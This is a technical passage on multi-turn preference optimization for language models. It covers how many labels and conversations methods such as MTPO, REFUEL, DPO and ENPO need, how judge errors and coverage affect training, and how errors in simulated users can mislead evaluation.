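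If each message has 100 tokens, a pair of conversations contains about 3,000 words, which take 12 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. Labeling the offline dataset would take 4,000 hours, and labeling every online pair would take 12,800. Online training would also have to stop for raters before each of the 1,000 updates. Wang and colleagues object to asking raters about every sample for both reasons.

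Repeated runs widen the gap. Shani and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ for each method. Six online runs of this size would need 768,000 conversations, while six offline runs could reuse the same 40,000. Their actual runs were also much longer than this example. If MTPO trained on 1.6 million conversations, as estimated earlier, it needed 800,000 verdicts. The policy started learning only after 1,000 steps, presumably to give the critic time to form useful estimates, and those steps alone used 32,000 conversations.

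Other online methods need different numbers of turns and judgments. REFUEL's two conversations share their opening turns, so a pair takes 15.5 turns on average instead of 20, but REFUEL trains on only the two replies where the conversations split. The game behind OMPO has a verdict at every turn, so the 64,000 pairs would need 640,000 verdicts. An algorithm can also get more comparisons from the same number of conversations by sampling four from each opening. The 128,000 conversations would then form 32,000 groups with six possible pairs each, or 192,000 pairs. Judging all of these pairs would cost much less with a trained judge than with human raters.

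Offline data can help in even smaller amounts. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) added synthetic conversations to the preference data for the language model Olmo 3 7B. Their benchmark compares a model's final reply in a conversation with its reply to the same request asked alone. A score below 50% means the earlier turns tend to make its replies worse. The model scored 35.0% after DPO without multi-turn data. Adding 10,000 conversations raised the score to 41.2%, and a different mixture of 20,000 raised it to 44.2%.

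The preferred reply in each of these pairs came from a stronger model than the rejected one, for example GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so no rater labeled them. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the last reply, so the result shows that a modest dataset can improve late replies. It doesn't show how much data DPO would need to learn to plan a whole conversation.

### The judge learns from old conversations

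MTPO is online in that it generates new conversations during training, but it collects no new labels for its preference model. Shani and colleagues trained that model once, on lessons from the starting teacher, then used it to judge every later policy, including those whose lessons differed greatly from its training data.

The coverage problem of offline DPO therefore moves to the judge. Let $\epsilon$ be the judge's average squared error on independent pairs of conversations from $\mu$, and let $C(\pi)$ again be the largest ratio between a conversation's probability under $\pi$ and its probability in that data. If $\hat\pi$ is the equilibrium of the penalized game according to the judge, then under the raters' true preferences

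$$P_\alpha(\hat\pi \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12 - \sqrt{C(\hat\pi)\,C(\pi')\,\epsilon} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

The judge gives $\hat\pi$ a score of at least 1/2 against every opponent. Its true score against an opponent $\pi'$ can fall below 1/2 by at most the judge's average error on pairs of conversations from $\hat\pi$ and $\pi'$. Coverage limits this error in the same way as in the bound for offline DPO.

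The preference model's error is easier to reduce than DPO's, which generally can't reach zero when users are unpredictable. The preference model takes the user's messages as input along with the assistant's, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, its error can approach zero on conversations like those it was trained on.

Coverage is especially difficult for pairs because the data must include both conversations' kinds, paired together. Suppose one in ten lessons from the starting teacher is as good as a typical lesson late in training. Only one pair in a hundred then compares two such lessons, so a dataset of 20,000 pairs contains about 200 of them. Late in training, nearly every pair the judge receives compares two lessons this good.

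The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the judge's training data, but this limit may be very loose. When users are predictable, the limit from the previous section becomes a factor of $e^{1/\alpha}$, which is $e^{200}$ for the $\alpha = 0.005$ used in the MTPO experiments.

Random mistakes by the judge do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose the judge reverses the correct verdict 20% of the time, regardless of what the conversations contain. A true win rate of 70% then looks like 62%, and every difference from 50% shrinks to 60% of its size. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium stays the same, but detecting a small difference takes about 2.8 times as many verdicts. With a penalty, the smaller differences have the same effect as raising $\alpha$ from 0.005 to 0.0083. If the judge instead consistently favors long conversations, training moves the policy toward them, and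 more sampling makes the policy follow this preference more closely.

### Adding fresh labels

An operator could correct the judge during training by labeling some conversations from the current policy. In the example, the operator could collect 10,000 of the 20,000 labels at the start and 2,500 after each of updates 200, 400, 600 and 800. Only about 25 of 2,500 pairs from the starting teacher would compare two good lessons, but most of the 2,500 fresh pairs would if the current teacher usually gives good lessons. Training would pause for labeling four times instead of 1,000.

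The evidence that fresh labels help comes mainly from outside dialogue, such as the control tasks in which a frozen reward model made SPO's baseline worse. The Car Dealer experiment showed no sign of such harm, since MTPO earned more with a fixed learned judge than with exact feedback on every new pair. But that judge only had to learn to prefer higher sale prices, which is simpler than judging whether a lesson was good.

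### Can models judge whole conversations?

*MUSIC* tries to improve such judges by changing their training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant and continues a stored conversation in two versions. In the better version, the assistant answers each user message normally. In the worse one, it turns each message into a related but different request and answers that instead. The transcript keeps the user's original messages, so the assistant appears to misunderstand them repeatedly. The paper compares a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B, trained on about 31,000 such pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones, with a model trained only on the ordinary pairs.

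The test of the two reward models used three-turn conversations simulated from 1,000 openings. At each turn, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and a reward model chose one. Gemini preferred the conversations in which the model with the additional training data chose the replies, and that model's advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that consists mainly of single-turn pairs, was 85.7% without the additional data and 87.2% with it.

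The results support training judges on differences that extend over several turns, but they don't measure accuracy on pairs of finished conversations. A reward model could do well in this test by choosing good individual replies, without recognizing when a question would help later in the conversation. Gemini also played the user, wrote the additional training data and judged the results, so the test measures agreement with Gemini. The paper acknowledges this dependence and suggests checking the method with human judgments.

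The worse conversations also fail in one artificial way. Late in training, a judge has to compare two fairly good conversations, and the differences between them may be much less obvious. *MUSIC* trains a Bradley-Terry reward model, which multi-turn RLHF or REFUEL could use directly. MTPO would need a preference model trained on the same kind of pairs.

### What the theory says about samples and labels

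Wang and colleagues count conversations and labels separately. When preferences follow a score, their procedure needs as many trajectories as the reinforcement learning algorithm would need with a known reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labels is at most

$$\frac{d^2}{\kappa^2 g^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the reward error that the algorithm tolerates, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns score gaps into preference probabilities. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how many trajectories in a row can each give new information about the score. If the score is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is roughly the number of features.

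The slope matters because it is hard to infer the size of the score gap from a nearly certain win. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 0.2 if scores differ by at most 1, and about 0.0066 if they can differ by 5. The bound on labels is roughly 870 times larger in the second case. If each turn can add as much as one point to the score, five turns can produce a gap of 5.

A number of labels that doesn't grow with the number of conversations can still be enormous. For problems with finitely many states and verdicts on individual replies, Wang and colleagues obtain bounds proportional to

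$$\frac{H^3|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{Y}|}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ conversations} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H^2|\mathcal{X}|^2|\mathcal{Y}|^2}{\kappa^2\epsilon^2} \;\text{ labels},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the allowed loss in expected score. With 100 states, ten replies, three turns and $\kappa = 0.2$, the second expression is about 8,000 times the first. The procedure saves labels mainly when the score depends on a few features while users' behavior is complicated.

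Wang and colleagues also consider ranking $K$ trajectories at once. Under a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, one ranking contains about $K/2$ independent comparisons, so the number of requests to raters falls by a factor roughly proportional to $K$. They doubt this would work as well in practice, because to get repeated comparisons of the same two trajectories, the rater would have to rank several copies of each as if they were unrelated.

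When preferences don't follow a score, the number of labels needed is no longer independent of the number of conversations. In the scheme with two learners that receive opposite rewards, every episode takes two conversations and one label. If each learner's regret after $K$ episodes is at most $10\sqrt{K}$, reducing the remaining exploitability to 0.05 takes at most 160,000 labels and 320,000 conversations. The theorem behind this bound covers several turns and random users, but a language model's regret would grow far faster than in this example.

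The 2026 results on exploration concern single replies. In the worst case that Nan and colleagues construct for INPO, the number of labels needed grows like $e^{1/(4\alpha)}$. This is possible because, in the equilibrium formula, a win rate 25 percentage points higher multiplies a reply's odds by $e^{1/(4\alpha)}$, so a reply can be common at equilibrium even if the starting policy almost never gives it. Under their bound, INPO can still be far from equilibrium with 90% probability after 6,700 pairs when $\alpha = 0.02$, and after 1.8 billion when $\alpha = 0.01$.

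Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) removes this exponential growth. It uses a second policy to find replies on which the current policy could still differ substantially from some alternative policy, given the data so far. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains the mirror descent updates, except possibly very close to the equilibrium. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that measures how hard the game is to explore. The average gap to equilibrium therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

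This rate is in terms of rounds, and each round needs more labels than the last. In every round, ENPO re-estimates the win rate of every reply in its growing dataset, which takes about $t^3$ comparisons in round $t$ and about $T^4/4$ over $T$ rounds. One hundred rounds take about 26 million comparisons. Halving the bound on the average gap takes four times as many rounds and about 6.5 billion comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they didn't try to minimize this number.

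| Result | Preferences | Turns | Labels or rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, scores | Known link function | Several | $d^2/(\kappa^2g^2)$ labels |
| Wang and colleagues, general | Any, judged by final state | Several | One label for every two conversations |
| INPO, worst case | Any | One | Of order $e^{1/(4\alpha)}$ labels |
| ENPO | Any | One | Gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, about $T^4/4$ labels |
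| BENPO | Any | One | Gap of order $\log T/T$ |

Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), the last method in the table, has the fastest rate per round, but it must fit an explicit preference model and solve a game in every round, which is impractical for a language model.

Treating a conversation as one long reply would not extend these guarantees to dialogue, because the policy doesn't control the user's messages.

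Nan and colleagues also tested a simplified version, DENPO, on an 8-billion-parameter model with 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. For each prompt, INPO sampled eight replies, while DENPO sampled two replies and four comparison replies. At the default step size, DENPO scored slightly lower than INPO on all four measures. With steps eight times as large and a weaker penalty, DENPO reached 55.1% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, while INPO fell to 17.7%. INPO's best result on the benchmark was 50.8%.

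DENPO tolerated large steps much better, but the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of exploration because DENPO also adds a term that stabilizes training. A fixed reward model supplied the training labels, so the experiment didn't involve cyclic preferences either.

### Errors in the simulated user

Collecting new labels cannot correct a simulated user that behaves unlike real users. A rater may judge a simulated conversation perfectly even though no real user would have responded as the simulated user did.

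Small differences between the simulator and a real user can add up over a conversation. Suppose the two would write the same message 98% of the time at each turn. Two ten-turn conversations contain 20 user messages, so both would match the real ones throughout in $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$ of cases, and the simulated win rate could be wrong by up to 33 percentage points. This is a worst case, since many differences in wording wouldn't change the verdict.

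Training also tends to favor strategies that the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 strategies all have a true win rate of 50%, but simulator errors shift their apparent win rates with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-looking strategy will appear to win about 62.5% of the time. Choosing it brings no real improvement, and running more simulated conversations would only give a more precise estimate of its inflated win rate.

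Graf and colleagues avoid simulating users because simulated conversations can drift and are expensive to generate. Instead, GPT-4.1 writes the earlier user messages from only the final request, not the assistant's replies. With 10,000 training conversations, DPO scored 41.2% using this data and 40.9% using a mixture that included conversations in which a model played the user. The benchmark's user messages also make sense without the assistant's replies, so it doesn't test whether a policy can respond to a user's reactions. Such data would not suit MTPO because a clarifying question would never receive an answer.

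Testing a policy with real users requires far fewer conversations than training it with them. A win rate measured on 400 pairs of conversations has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. An operator could train entirely in simulation and use 800 real conversations, two per pair, to check whether the trained policy still beats the starting model.
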